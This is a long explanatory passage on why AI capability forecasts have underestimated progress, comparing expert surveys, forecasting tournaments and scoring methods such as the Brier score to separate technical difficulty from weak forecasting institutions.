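# Why AI capability forecasts miss: technical difficulty, weak institutions, and how to tell them apart

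## What a capability forecast is, how it is scored, and two explanations for its failure

A capability forecast is a dated statement about what artificial intelligence systems will be able to do, ideally with a probability or a range. For example, "There is a 40% chance that AI will help to solve a Millennium Prize Problem by 2030" is a capability forecast, but "AI will soon transform mathematics" is not, because it has no date and no observation could show it to be wrong. Governments, investors and AI companies plan around such forecasts, which have often missed. Recent misses have more often underestimated AI capabilities than overestimated them. AI progress may simply have been hard to predict with the knowledge of the time, or better habits of recording, scoring and checking forecasts might have caught the errors.

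Most of these forecasts concern frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Researchers compare models using benchmarks. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, such as several hundred mathematics problems with known answers.

Training compute, algorithmic progress, and post-training drive most of the progress in AI capabilities. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, and a developer can raise it by buying more chips or running them for longer. Algorithmic progress is improvement in methods that lets a developer reach the same performance with less compute. Post-training is the training that follows a model's first large stage of learning to predict text, and it includes reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for right answers or finished tasks. These three can change separately, so a forecaster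 who projects training compute correctly may still miss a jump that comes from a new post-training method. Todd (2026) reviewed his own forecasts from the year before in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* and counted four drivers: the first training stage, reinforcement learning, the compute a model uses while answering, and the software that lets it act as an agent.

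### What a forecast has to contain

A complete forecast has a target, a measure, a date, a probability or range, and a resolution rule, which is a procedure, fixed in advance, for settling the question. *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, published by the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), gives an example with all five parts. In it, Dan Mayland explains how he answered a question from FRI's standing panel of AI experts. (A superforecaster is someone with a top record in earlier forecasting tournaments, mostly on world events.) The target was AI solving, or substantially helping to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems, seven famous problems in mathematics. The measure was recognition of the solution by the Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers the prizes. Mayland gave 2% for 2027, 40% for 2030 and 80% for 2040. If AI only helped, the resolution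 rule also required five specialists to agree that the AI-assisted part was original, important and unlikely to exist without the AI.

The details of a resolution rule can matter more than the target. The Clay Mathematics Institute will consider a solution only after it has been published in a qualifying outlet, at least two more years have passed, and mathematicians have generally accepted it. Mayland noticed the two-year wait and therefore gave 2027 only a 2% chance. In September 2026 OpenAI published a solution to one of the Institute's seven prize problems, the Navier–Stokes problem on the equations of fluid flow. Under the two-year rule, that solution cannot count before September 2028, so it cannot resolve the 2027 question as "yes". Mayland's forecast will probably score almost perfectly, even though the solution was published more than a year before the deadline. It was a good forecast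 of the Institute's procedure, but it is weak evidence of how well anyone judged what AI could do.

Another rule could score the same result differently. Metaculus' *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem* (2024), a question on a public forecasting platform, requires an AI system "operating independently" and publication in a peer-reviewed journal. The European Mathematical Society's *EMS statement on Navier–Stokes announcement* (2026) describes the solution as joint work by mathematicians and AI models. Joint work easily meets FRI's "substantially assist" criterion, but it may never satisfy "operating independently", even if a peer-reviewed journal publishes it.

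Even professionals find it hard to write good rules for settling forecasting questions. In *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026) estimate that about 8% of Metaculus questions are annulled. They also had an expert settle 100 machine-written questions by hand. The expert annulled three, two of them because the sources named in the rules did not publish the required data.

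### Four kinds of target

Forecasts of benchmark scores are the easiest to settle. In August 2025 Todd forecast that AI would reach 32% by the end of 2026 on FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard original mathematics problems. By September 2026 the score was 94%. A number like that looks like a plain property of a model, but Costa (2026), in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, argues that it is an observation with many ingredients. In slightly simplified form, Costa writes it as

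Y = h(θ; p, r, j) + ε

Here Y is the score, θ the model's underlying ability at a given date, h the benchmark version, p the prompting or agent set-up, r the computing budget for answering, j the judge or scoring procedure, and ε noise. If a forecast leaves p, r or j open, the score can change while the model stays the same. The benchmark version matters too. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* page records a June 2026 update that addressed errors in 42% of the benchmark's problems. A 2025 forecast of "the FrontierMath score at the end of 2026" therefore has two possible answers unless its rule specifies the version.

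Forecasts of named feats, such as solving a Millennium Prize Problem, are about things people clearly care about, but it is hard to decide when the feat is complete and how much of the work the AI did.

General thresholds are harder still. The best known is "high-level machine intelligence", which the largest surveys of AI researchers define as the point where unaided machines outperform humans at every task. An older survey wording required only that machines perform most professions as well as a typical human. Wording can move the answer by decades. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND review that language models largely drafted and the researchers checked, compares two answers from a single 2023 survey. The median date for high-level machine intelligence was 2047, but for the full automation of labour, which sounds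 like nearly the same thing, it was 2116.

Forecasts of practical effects must account for everything that stands between a working system and its use. FRI's panel also estimated what share of US ride-hailing trips self-driving vehicles would provide. The share was 0.27% at the end of 2024. For 2027, Mayland's median forecast was 2.2% and the median among the panel's experts was 7.3%. He attributed the difference to the weight he gave to regulation and to the physical work of expanding from city to city. A forecaster who was right about the driving software could still be wrong about the share of trips. Sarma and colleagues similarly argue that a computer scientist who expects human-level AI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on jobs until 2045 may both be correct.

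### Scoring

The usual measure of a forecast's error is the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower is better. If Anna gives an event a 10% chance, Ben gives it 30%, and it happens, Anna scores (0.10 − 1)² = 0.81 and Ben scores (0.30 − 1)² = 0.49. Had it not happened, Anna would have scored 0.01 and Ben 0.09. Someone who answers 50% to every question scores 0.25 each time. A forecaster's Brier score over many questions is the average of their scores on each one.

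The score comes from weather forecasting. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, wanted a measure that forecasters could not improve by saying something other than what they believed. A little algebra shows why this one works. If an event's true chance is q and the forecaster states p, the expected score is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The first term on the right is zero only when p equals q, so forecasters get their best expected score by reporting the probability they believe. The second term is the same for every forecaster, however skilled. For an event with a true chance of 30%, it is 0.21.

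Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match how often the events happen. When a well-calibrated forecaster gives events a 70% chance, about 70% of them happen. Brier checked the calibration of 85 rain forecasts by grouping them by stated probability. Rain fell no more than half the time in any group, even when the forecast was 80% or higher. The forecasters could tell wetter days from drier ones, but their probabilities were too high.

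For forecasts given as ranges, the matching check is interval coverage. About eight in ten outcomes should land inside a forecaster's 80% ranges. If fewer do, the ranges were too narrow, and if many more do, they were too wide to be very useful. Todd counted three of his forecasts from the FRI panel inside his ranges and two outside, though some of the target dates had not yet arrived. If those were 80% ranges, we would expect four hits, but a perfectly calibrated forecaster would still get three or fewer out of five about a quarter of the time. The count alone is therefore weak evidence of poor calibration. It is slightly more informative that both misses were too slow.

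A low error can also reflect an easy question, so to show skill, forecasters must beat a simple rule called a naive baseline. The World Meteorological Organization's Joint Working Group on Forecast Verification Research lists "no change" and the long-run average as common baselines. In Brier's example of ten rain forecasts, the forecasters scored 0.19 on an older scale that runs to 2 and gives twice today's figures. It rained on three of the ten occasions, and forecasting a 30% chance every time would have scored 0.42. The forecasters' error was therefore a little under half the baseline's.

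The choice of baseline can determine whether an AI forecast looks good or bad. If the best score on a benchmark rose from 20% to 40% in a year, a baseline of "no change" gives 40% for the following year, and "the trend continues" gives 60%. If a forecaster predicts 55% and the result is 70%, the forecast misses by 15 points, which is half the error of "no change" but one and a half times the error of the trend. For an unprecedented feat, there may be no sensible baseline. One Millennium Prize Problem had been solved in the 25 years since the prizes began, but Mayland declined to treat that as a rate because some of the problems are far older than the prizes.

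One miss proves little under any of these measures. Even if Anna's 10% was exactly right, the event had a one in ten chance of happening. The outcome does favour Ben's forecast by three to one, but a few more questions could easily reverse that. Bosse and colleagues note that each question yields only one draw, so it takes many questions to tell a good 70% forecast from a poor 60% one. On questions whose true chance is 70%, the better forecaster gains an average of 0.01 per question, with a standard deviation of about 0.09. It therefore takes roughly 340 independent questions for the average gain to reach twice its standard error. AI forecasts are also far from independent. If progress as a whole speeds up, a forecaster who expected the old pace will miss on mathematics, coding and revenue together, and those three misses are closer to one piece of evidence than to three.

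### Two explanations

If forecasters' errors still turn out larger or more one-sided than chance would produce, one explanation is technical immaturity, meaning that theory, data and measures do not yet permit good forecasts. Sarma and colleagues liken the field to the early days of climate projection and say it may be "pre-paradigmatic", in the philosopher Thomas Kuhn's sense that its practitioners do not yet agree on what counts as evidence. They add that, when they wrote, forecasts of human-level general AI had produced no settled cases to learn from. If this explanation is right, careful forecasters should miss about as badly as careless ones, and errors should shrink as data accumulate and measures improve.

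The other explanation is institutional weakness, meaning that forecasts fail because nobody makes the people and organisations involved record, score, disclose, check or correct them. The same review also supports this explanation. It found that influential models of AI timelines usually came from single teams or individuals, and that outsiders had not systematically tried to reproduce the results or look for coding errors. If this explanation is right, errors should repeat even though they could have been avoided. For example, a forecaster might make the same mistake twice because nobody scored the first forecast, or get a forecast wrong because a company did not publish a figure it had.

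Some evidence fits either explanation at first glance. Costa found that many closed models, whose developers do not release them for download, have no public estimate of training compute. At least part of this gap exists because developers chose not to disclose the figures, since they are in a position to know how much compute they used. To an outside forecaster, though, the lack of data can look like a sign of immaturity.

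Both explanations can hold at once, even for one person's forecasts. Todd gives two main reasons why his early forecasts were too slow. In early 2025 it was unclear whether the faster progress seen since 2024 would last, and he often split the difference between the faster trend and the slower one. That looks like technical difficulty. He had also not fully appreciated that, on a steady exponential trend, a rise from 2% to 4% is as big a step as a rise from 10% to 20%. A reviewer could have caught that mistake. The two problems can also make each other worse, since a field that scores few forecasts collects little data on what works, and reviewers have little to check forecasts against if the field has no agreed measures. Other forecasting fields with longer records offer some ways to tell the two apart.

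Some error may fit neither explanation. The term q(1 − q) stays in the expected score however good the forecaster is. Better knowledge can shrink it by turning a 30% chance into a 5% or a 90% one, but whether a particular risky research project succeeds this year or next may stay uncertain whatever practices are used.

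## Surveys of AI researchers

AI researchers have been predicting when human-level AI will arrive for more than fifty years. In 1972 Donald Michie polled people attending a lecture series at University College London. According to *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2019), most of them thought that something like human-level machine intelligence was at least 50 years away. Forty years later, Müller and Bostrom, in *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (2016), asked experts when machines would be able to do most human professions at least as well as a typical human. The median estimate was a 50% chance by 2040.

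In 2012 Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala analysed 95 older predictions of when human-level AI would arrive. The experts' dates contradicted one another, and as a group they looked no different from non-experts' dates or from earlier predictions that had already failed. Both experts and non-experts most often placed human-level AI 15 to 25 years ahead of the time of writing. Critics of surveys still cite this result. Breezy Scroll's *AI researchers suggest a 5% probability of human extinction*, which reports Émile Torres's view that expert polls have a poor track record, describes the 2012 finding as showing that experts were no more accurate than the public. That slightly overstates the finding, because human-level AI had not arrived and nobody could score most of the predictions. The result is still discouraging, since expertise made no visible difference to the dates people chose.

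Most survey figures people quote today come from the Expert Survey on Progress in AI. Katja Grace, who leads the research project AI Impacts, has run it four times, in 2016, 2022, 2023 and December 2024.

### Who answers, and how the headline date is made

Grace's team surveys people who have recently published at leading AI venues. In 2016 and 2022 it used two large machine-learning conferences, NeurIPS and ICML, and in 2023 it added four more venues. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) reports that the 2023 invitation reached 18,459 working email addresses and drew 2,778 responses, a rate of 15%. The invitation mentioned only "the future of AI progress", so that people worried about AI risk would have no special reason to accept. The team paid respondents $50 for about 16 minutes' work.

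Grace argues in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that a 15% response rate is normal for such a survey, citing an analysis that would predict about 10% for an invitation list of that size. The team also compared a sample of respondents with a sample of non-respondents. Industry researchers were only 61% as common among respondents as among non-respondents, and highly cited researchers were also less likely to reply, but the team found no sign of a strong bias in the results.

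Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report on the newest survey, gives 19,874 invitations and a 10% response rate, with 1,580 respondents left after the team removed people it had invited by mistake. Staff at frontier AI companies know the most about unreleased models, but the researchers think they are probably under-represented, because those companies publish less and less at the venues from which the sample comes.

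Respondents answer questions about dates in one of two forms, which the team assigns at random. Half of them receive fixed probabilities: in how many years will there be a 10%, a 50% and a 90% chance that the milestone is feasible? The other half receive fixed years: what is the chance that it will be feasible within 10, 20 or 50 years? Either way, each person supplies three points on a curve of probability against time. The team fits a smooth curve, called a gamma distribution, to each person's three points and then averages the curves:

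F(t) = [F₁(t) + F₂(t) + … + Fₙ(t)] / n

Here Fᵢ(t) is respondent i's fitted probability that the milestone will be feasible within t years, and n is the number of respondents. The headline date is the year in which F reaches 50%. This date, often called the median, is the median of the averaged curve and can differ from the middle respondent's answer. If half the respondents gave a 90% chance that the milestone would be feasible by 2047 and the other half gave a 10% chance, the headline date would be 2047, even though no respondent put the chance at 50%.

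Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, notes that the fitting and the averaging require judgement calls. For example, a gamma curve has only two parameters, so it usually cannot pass exactly through three points. The team also had to assign a number to answers of "never", and in 2023 it used 100 million years.

### How the dates have moved

The table gives the headline dates for the two broadest questions: when unaided machines will be better and cheaper than human workers at every task, and when they will be at every occupation. AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* lists the numbers of respondents.

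| Survey | Respondents | 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence | 50% chance of full automation of labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2136 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 |
| December 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 2098 |

Researchers' forecast date for high-level machine intelligence hardly changed between 2016 and 2022. *Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022) reports a similar result from a separate survey in late 2019, an even chance by 2060. Zhang and colleagues also resurveyed some of the 2016 respondents, whose combined forecast had moved from 2062 to 2076, although the sample was too small to rule out chance.

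The forecast date for high-level machine intelligence came forward by 13 years, and the date for full automation of labour by 48 years, in the fourteen months between the 2022 and 2023 surveys. ChatGPT launched during that period. The four new venues do not explain the change, since the 2023 respondents who had published at the two original conferences gave very similar answers to the full sample. Chance does not explain it either, since Grace and colleagues report p = 0.0001 for the change in the high-level machine intelligence forecast among respondents who received fixed probabilities. By December 2024 that forecast had come forward another five years. Respondents placed high-level machine intelligence 45 years away in 2016 and 18 years away in 2024.

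Forecasts for narrower tasks moved much less. The 2022 and 2023 surveys shared 32 tasks, such as folding laundry and writing a hit song. On average, the forecast dates for these tasks moved one year earlier, though 11 moved later. The respondents may have been consistent, since a small change in the expected pace of progress can move a distant date by decades. Or the distant dates may mostly follow the general mood about AI, which changed a great deal in the fourteen months between the surveys.

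Researchers' forecast dates shifted between the 2022 and 2023 surveys but did not converge. Individual answers in 2023 still ranged from a few years to more than a century. The confidence band around the average curve was narrower in 2023 only because the survey had more respondents.

### Why similar questions give answers decades apart

Respondents put full automation of labour 69 years after high-level machine intelligence in the 2023 survey, and 56 years after it in the newest one. This gap is puzzling because an occupation is a bundle of tasks, so machines that can do every task should be able to do every occupation. Grace and colleagues assign the two questions at random, so the gap must come from the questions and not from differences between respondents.

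Sarma and colleagues suggest that respondents predicted a later date for full automation of labour because it also requires economic deployment. But the question included the instruction "Think feasibility, not adoption." Some respondents may have ignored this instruction or misread the question, as this careful review did, since they had only 16 minutes for the survey.

The order of the questions is a more plausible explanation for the gap. Respondents asked about occupations first estimated when the work of truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers would be automated. They then had to think of an occupation that would be among the last to be automated, and estimate a date for that too, before estimating when all labour would be. Someone who has just said that one job will last until 2100 cannot consistently say that machines will be able to do all jobs by 2050. Respondents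 asked about tasks had no such prompt, and only they were told to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Grace and colleagues say that they do not know what accounts for the gap.

Even a single question gets different answers when it is asked in two forms. In 2023, respondents given fixed probabilities put an even chance of high-level machine intelligence 17 years away, while those given fixed years put it 34 years away. The surveys have also used another method since the first survey, described in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017). Respondents estimate how far their own area has come towards human level since they started working in it, and the team extrapolates to a date. In 2023 that gave a median of 19 years. Researchers surveyed in the same month therefore put something like human-level AI 17, 19, 34 or 93 years away,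 depending on how the team asked.

Alexander, in *Through a Glass Darkly*, compares this with opinion polls in which a small change of wording sways people who have no settled view. The comparison fits respondents' own accounts, since only 7.6% said they had thought "a great deal" about when high-level machine intelligence would arrive. If the forecasts came from technical knowledge, we might also expect experienced researchers and newcomers to give different dates, but neither years in the field nor citation counts made a significant difference. However, respondents who took their first degree in Asia expected high-level machine intelligence 11 years earlier than everyone else.

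*AI Impacts Survey December 2023 Edition*, a commentary on the forum LessWrong, argues that the survey's two headline dates, 2047 and 2116, make no sense together and that respondents were thinking more clearly when they gave the earlier one. That may be right, and recent progress makes 2116 look very late. But the commentary relies on other evidence to choose between the answers, and a reader who has that evidence needs the survey less.

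Framing effects distort comparisons over time less, because the team has kept the wording nearly unchanged. Even the longer of the two 2023 estimates, 34 years, was below the combined 2022 estimate of 37 years. Researchers did come to expect human-level AI sooner, though no single date represents what they expect.

### Grading the milestones

The forecast dates for some of the narrower milestones have now passed. In 2023 Alexander graded 32 of these forecasts by comparing the year AI first reached each milestone with the median date from the 2016 survey. The forecasts at first looked very accurate. The researchers had said that AI would write a good high-school history essay in 2023 and play poker well enough to win the World Series in 2019, and Alexander judged both dates exactly right. By his count, six milestones came earlier than the median date and six came later, though a strict reading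 of his list gives eight that were late or overdue. Only the Angry Birds result fell outside the researchers' 90% ranges, because AI had still not beaten the best human players.

This is the strongest evidence that defenders of the surveys have. In 2016, few people outside the field would have predicted so accurately when AI would be able to write a history essay, and the researchers' errors showed little overall bias towards optimism or pessimism.

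The 2022 survey covered the same tasks in the same words, but its forecasts were much less accurate. Alexander counted nine milestones that AI had reached by the time he wrote. All nine came before the respondents' median dates, and respondents had given eight of them less than a 10% chance of coming so early.

Three of the nine had already happened when the respondents answered. A program called Pluribus had beaten leading poker professionals in 2019, yet the median date for the poker milestone was 2027. AI had written simple sorting programs and grouped unfamiliar objects in images in 2021, yet the median date for both tasks was 2025. Respondents may have assumed that nobody would ask them about something already done, and so read the tasks as harder than they were. Alexander therefore looked at five other milestones, which couldn't have caused this confusion because ChatGPT reached them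 about three months after the survey closed. Respondents had put them between four and ten years away.

The first group of errors could have been corrected without foresight, by a short summary of existing results or an hour of checking. Outsiders could not have foreseen ChatGPT, so the second group partly reflects the real difficulty of forecasting, as well as what OpenAI had chosen not to disclose.

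Alexander draws on Platt's law to explain why researchers did so well in 2016 and so badly in 2022. The law is the observation that forecasters always seem to put human-level AI about 30 years away. On this view, people choose a number of years based on how hard a task sounds and add it to the current date. In the six years between the surveys, the typical milestone's date slipped by three years, halfway between not moving and staying the same number of years away. The median dates also support this view, because they look more like round numbers than calculations. In 2016, 15 of the 32 were exactly ten years away, and in 2022, 16 were exactly five years away.

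If that is how respondents chose their dates, some of the accuracy of the 2016 forecasts was luck. Someone who always predicts that AI will be able to write history essays in seven years will be exactly right once, seven years before it happens.

The 2022 respondents were also poor at predicting the order in which AI would reach the milestones, which is a separate error from misjudging its general pace. They expected AI to manage Angry Birds first, and the correlation between their expected order and the actual order was only about 0.1 to 0.2.

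Alexander's grades need some caution because whether AI has reached a milestone is often a matter of judgement. But nine errors were in the same direction, so grading a few tasks differently would not balance the record.

### The mathematics milestone

The largest miss so far concerns mathematics. Researchers surveyed in 2016 gave a median date of 2066 for AI routinely proving new theorems good enough for top journals, and by 2022 the median was 2037. In 2023 Grace's team also asked when AI could take a list of long-standing unsolved problems, such as the Millennium Prize Problems, and solve one "without more input from humans". According to VentureBeat's *Survey says there’s a 50% chance AI beats humans at all tasks*, respondents put this 27 years away, or in about 2050. Todd reports a median of about 2054 in the December 2024 survey.

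The forecast date for solving a famous mathematics problem moved about four years later, while the date for high-level machine intelligence moved five years earlier. This was despite AlphaProof, a system from Google DeepMind, reaching silver-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2024. Respondents also expected machines to outperform humans at every task by 2042, but to need another 12 years to solve one of these problems. Both forecasts could be right, since a machine could be better than every mathematician and still be unable to solve problems that have gone unsolved for a century. But probably nobody had compared the two answers, since each respondent in 2023 dated only four of the 39 tasks.

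AI solved the Navier–Stokes problem in September 2026, less than two years after the respondents answered, so the median date was about 28 years too late. Todd adds that by October AI had solved hundreds of other important open problems. The team defines a task as feasible if one of the best-resourced laboratories could do it within a year. Under that definition, the median date would still be far too late even if a strict grader ruled that the mathematicians' share in the Navier–Stokes solution broke the condition about human input.

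A median date does not show how accurate the researchers' probabilities were. They may have given 2026 a 1% chance or a 10% chance, and the Brier score penalizes the first more. Many other forecasters also missed the mathematics breakthrough. Todd, who expected faster progress than most, gave a related milestone a 7% chance by the end of 2027. He names Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, as one of the few people who predicted the breakthrough, in July 2025. With so many people making predictions, someone was likely to be right. When careful and casual forecasters alike miss an event, it was probably hard to foresee, so the mathematics result is some of the better evidence for technical immaturity. Still, a reviewer could have noticed in 2024 that the dates for mathematics and for high-level machine intelligence were hard to reconcile.

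### Opinion without a track record

The surveys use a large sample and stable wording, so they are good at measuring how widely researchers disagree and how their opinions change. Grace calls the forecasts rough estimates and says there is little reason to think them highly reliable. But she argues that governments cannot avoid guessing about the future of AI, because a decision to regulate or not already rests on a guess. If nobody has a trustworthy model, the stated guesses of many informed people are often better than the unstated guesses of whoever makes the decision.

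Averaging improves on individual guesses only to the extent that their errors cancel out. The errors on the nine milestones that Alexander graded from the 2022 survey were all in the same direction, so a larger sample would have made the estimates more precise without correcting the dates.

It is harder to tell from the surveys who forecasts well. The team publishes the answers anonymously, each person sees only a few of the tasks, and only about 6% of the 2022 respondents had also answered in 2016. This design suits an opinion survey because it keeps the questionnaire short and the answers frank, but it also means that no respondent builds up a record, learns from a score or has any reason to practise. Grace and colleagues say that their participants are experts in AI, not in forecasting. By contrast, FRI questions its standing panel every month, as *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025)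 describes, and can score the answers.

Slow publication is a separate weakness, and easier to fix. Researchers answered the newest survey in December 2024, but AI Impacts did not publish the results until September 2026, the same month AI solved the Navier–Stokes problem. When Sarma and colleagues reviewed the field for policymakers in early 2026, the most recent large survey they could cite was from October 2023. They therefore gave 2047 as the researchers' date for high-level machine intelligence, though researchers had moved it to 2042 more than a year earlier.

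## Forecasting tournaments and expert panels

Organisers of forecasting tournaments write questions with resolution rules, record each person's answers, score them and sometimes pay for accuracy. These steps are most of what the surveys of AI researchers lack. If AI forecasts fail mainly because nobody scores them, tournament forecasters should do clearly better than survey respondents. Five scored exercises since 2019 allow a rough test of this, and forecasters underestimated progress on benchmarks in four of them.

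### Early contests

In 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning professor at the University of California, Berkeley, ran a contest on the forecasting platform Hypermind. Experienced forecasters predicted the best AI scores on several benchmarks for each June from 2022 to 2025. Two of the benchmarks were MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems, and MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects. The best model at the time solved about 7% of MATH. The forecasters' combined prediction for June 2022 was 12.7%, and the actual score was 50.3%. On MMLU they predicted 57.1%, and the score was 67.5%. Progress fell short of the forecasts on only one benchmark, which tested whether image classifiers could still correctly label deliberately altered pictures.

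The forecasters' ranges were also too narrow. Sarma and colleagues quote Steinhardt's finding that true performance fell in "the far right tail of their predicted distributions". Steinhardt repeated the exercise for 2023, and most forecasters were again too low. Reviews differ on who did worst. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) reports that AI experts had expected even less progress than the contest's forecasters. According to Sarma and colleagues, Hypermind's superforecasters missed by the widest margins, and the Metaculus crowd and Steinhardt himself were the best calibrated. They add that machine-learning researchers had improved by the second year and superforecasters had not, so the two accounts are consistent if the experts did worst at first and then learned faster.

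In 2019, the grant-maker Open Philanthropy commissioned 111 forecasting questions from Metaculus, with prize money for good forecasts. The questions covered much more than benchmarks and were due to resolve between six months and more than six years ahead. By June 2023, 69 had resolved clearly. When Open Philanthropy pooled those 69, the crowd showed no overall bias towards fast or slow progress because its errors cancelled out. It had expected too little progress on benchmarks and too much growth in computing power and in the number of research papers.

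Some of those other measures are weak indicators of AI capabilities. The computing questions, for example, included the world's 500 largest supercomputers, which mostly run scientific simulations. The benchmark result is therefore more relevant, and it is in the same direction as the results of Steinhardt's contests.

The crowd's accuracy was also poor. Metaculus scores a numerical forecast by how much probability it puts near the true value. Higher scores are better, and a forecast that treats every value in the allowed range as equally likely scores zero. The crowd averaged 0.70 on these questions, against 2.17 for all numerical questions on the site. Forecasts were no better on questions with more forecasters, and those for questions due in about two years were no worse than those for questions due within one.

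These forecasters had clear rules, public scores and a financial incentive, yet did only slightly better than chance, which is some evidence for technical immaturity. Open Philanthropy suggests they may also have done poorly because they put less effort than usual into these questions. In a smaller set of Metaculus questions from 2019 and 2020, top forecasters and AI safety specialists averaged 1.77. The choice of forecasters may have mattered, though the comparison is loose because the questions were different.

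### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) ran a larger test between June and October 2022. In its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, 169 superforecasters and subject experts answered 172 questions on AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. FRI rewarded them for accuracy and persuasive arguments. By mid-2025, 38 questions had resolved. FRI's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities that each group had assigned to four AI outcomes that occurred.

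| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25.0% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a test of reading long passages | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The superforecasters could have known about the jump that had surprised Steinhardt's forecasters, because a Google model scored 50.3% on MATH at the end of June 2022, in the tournament's first month. The superforecasters still gave less than a 10% chance to the score that AI reached three years later.

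Part of the reason is that the superforecasters expected the inputs to AI progress to grow slowly. Hadshar's *XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs* compares the tournament's forecasts with estimates from the research group Epoch AI. Superforecasters expected spending on the largest training runs to grow by 6% to 11% a year, while Epoch AI's range was 34% to 91%. They expected algorithmic progress to cut the compute needed for a given performance by a factor of 1.2 to 1.6 a year, against Epoch AI's 1.6 to 4.5. Multiplying the two growth rates gives at most about 1.8 times a year for the superforecasters and at least about 2.1 for Epoch AI. The superforecasters' median forecast for the cost of the largest training run in 2024 was $35 million, below Epoch AI's estimate of $60 million for 2023.

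Discussion between the two groups made the experts' forecasts of training costs worse, although debate is one of the proposed remedies for poor forecasts. The experts, who were better informed, started with much higher and more accurate figures than the superforecasters and then lowered them, while the superforecasters raised theirs only a little. Participants who argued for low figures made reasonable points about the recent past: training costs had stayed near $10 million for several years, and companies were cutting budgets.

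### Whether simple rules did better

FRI also compared the participants with two naive baselines, "no change" and "the current trend continues". Individual forecasters beat neither. The median of everyone's forecasts was more accurate by about one standard deviation and may have been slightly better than "no change", but it didn't beat the trend baseline.

FRI reports the comparison for all 38 questions together, including those on climate technology and nuclear weapons, so it doesn't show whether simply extrapolating trends would have forecast AI better than the experts did. FRI explains that the rules did well partly because many questions concerned unlikely events that did not happen, or quantities that change slowly.

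The "no change" rule must have done badly on the three AI benchmarks, because scores rose more than even people who expected a rise had predicted. Its overall success must therefore have come from other topics. The trend rule probably did well on MATH. The best score rose from about 7% in March 2021 to 50% in June 2022, and a straight line through those two points reaches 100% by early 2024, well before the question's date of June 2025. However, the extrapolated forecast depends on which points a forecaster chooses, and an event such as an olympiad gold medal has no trend to extend. The tournament therefore supports extrapolation as a check on judgement, but it does not prove that extrapolation was better on AI.

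### Why expecting little change hurt superforecasters

Superforecasters earned their title mostly on questions about world events over a few months to two years. Governments usually stay in power and ceasefires usually hold or fail as they have before, so someone who expects little change is usually right. In *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI*, Sempere suggests that people may pick up the habit of expecting little change from short-term questions without noticing, then apply it to questions where it does harm.

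Scoring does little to correct the habit. Sempere, a member of the forecasting group Samotsvety, asks readers to imagine a catastrophe with a 2% chance of happening each year. If it first happens in the fiftieth year, a forecaster who always said 0% will have scored perfectly for 49 years, slightly better than one who correctly said 2%. Even with the fiftieth year included, their average Brier scores are 0.0200 and 0.0196 respectively, so a tournament would need a very long record to distinguish them.

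AI benchmark scores usually grow rapidly, so a forecast of little change is a forecast that the growth will stop. Forecasters can also move toward such a forecast after starting with a better one. On one of the Metaculus questions, about an index of image-classification scores in June 2021, the crowd's first forecast was close to the eventual result. Forecasters then lowered it over several months in which no better model appeared, but the index jumped before the deadline and their forecast was too low.

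The same caution helped superforecasters elsewhere in the 2022 tournament. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 per kilogram in 2024, and the domain experts expected $3.50. The actual price was $7.50. Both groups also greatly overestimated how much carbon dioxide machines would capture from the air, and the experts were again further off. Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that the two groups were about equally accurate overall. The experts' advantage on AI therefore doesn't show that they were better forecasters in general. They may have known more about AI, or they may have been more optimistic about technology, which made their forecasts more accurate for AI but less accurate for climate technology.

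### A year-ahead survey that came close

Forecasters did much better in a survey about 2025 run by AI Digest, a website that explains AI developments. The survey attracted 421 people, mostly through the site's newsletter and posts on X. They were an unusual group. Half expected machines to outperform humans at every task by 2030, and three-quarters gave more than a 10% chance that this would lead to extremely bad outcomes. Most of those with AI experience had five years or less.

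The table gives their median forecasts for the end of 2025, as Epoch AI reports them. Figures in brackets include o3, a reasoning model from OpenAI.

| Measure | Starting value | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (open-ended machine-learning research tasks; human experts = 1) | 0.60 (0.61) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| FrontierMath | 2% (24%) | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software faults) | 55% (71.7%) | 88% | 80.9% |
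| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (hacking competition tasks) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the country's top problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

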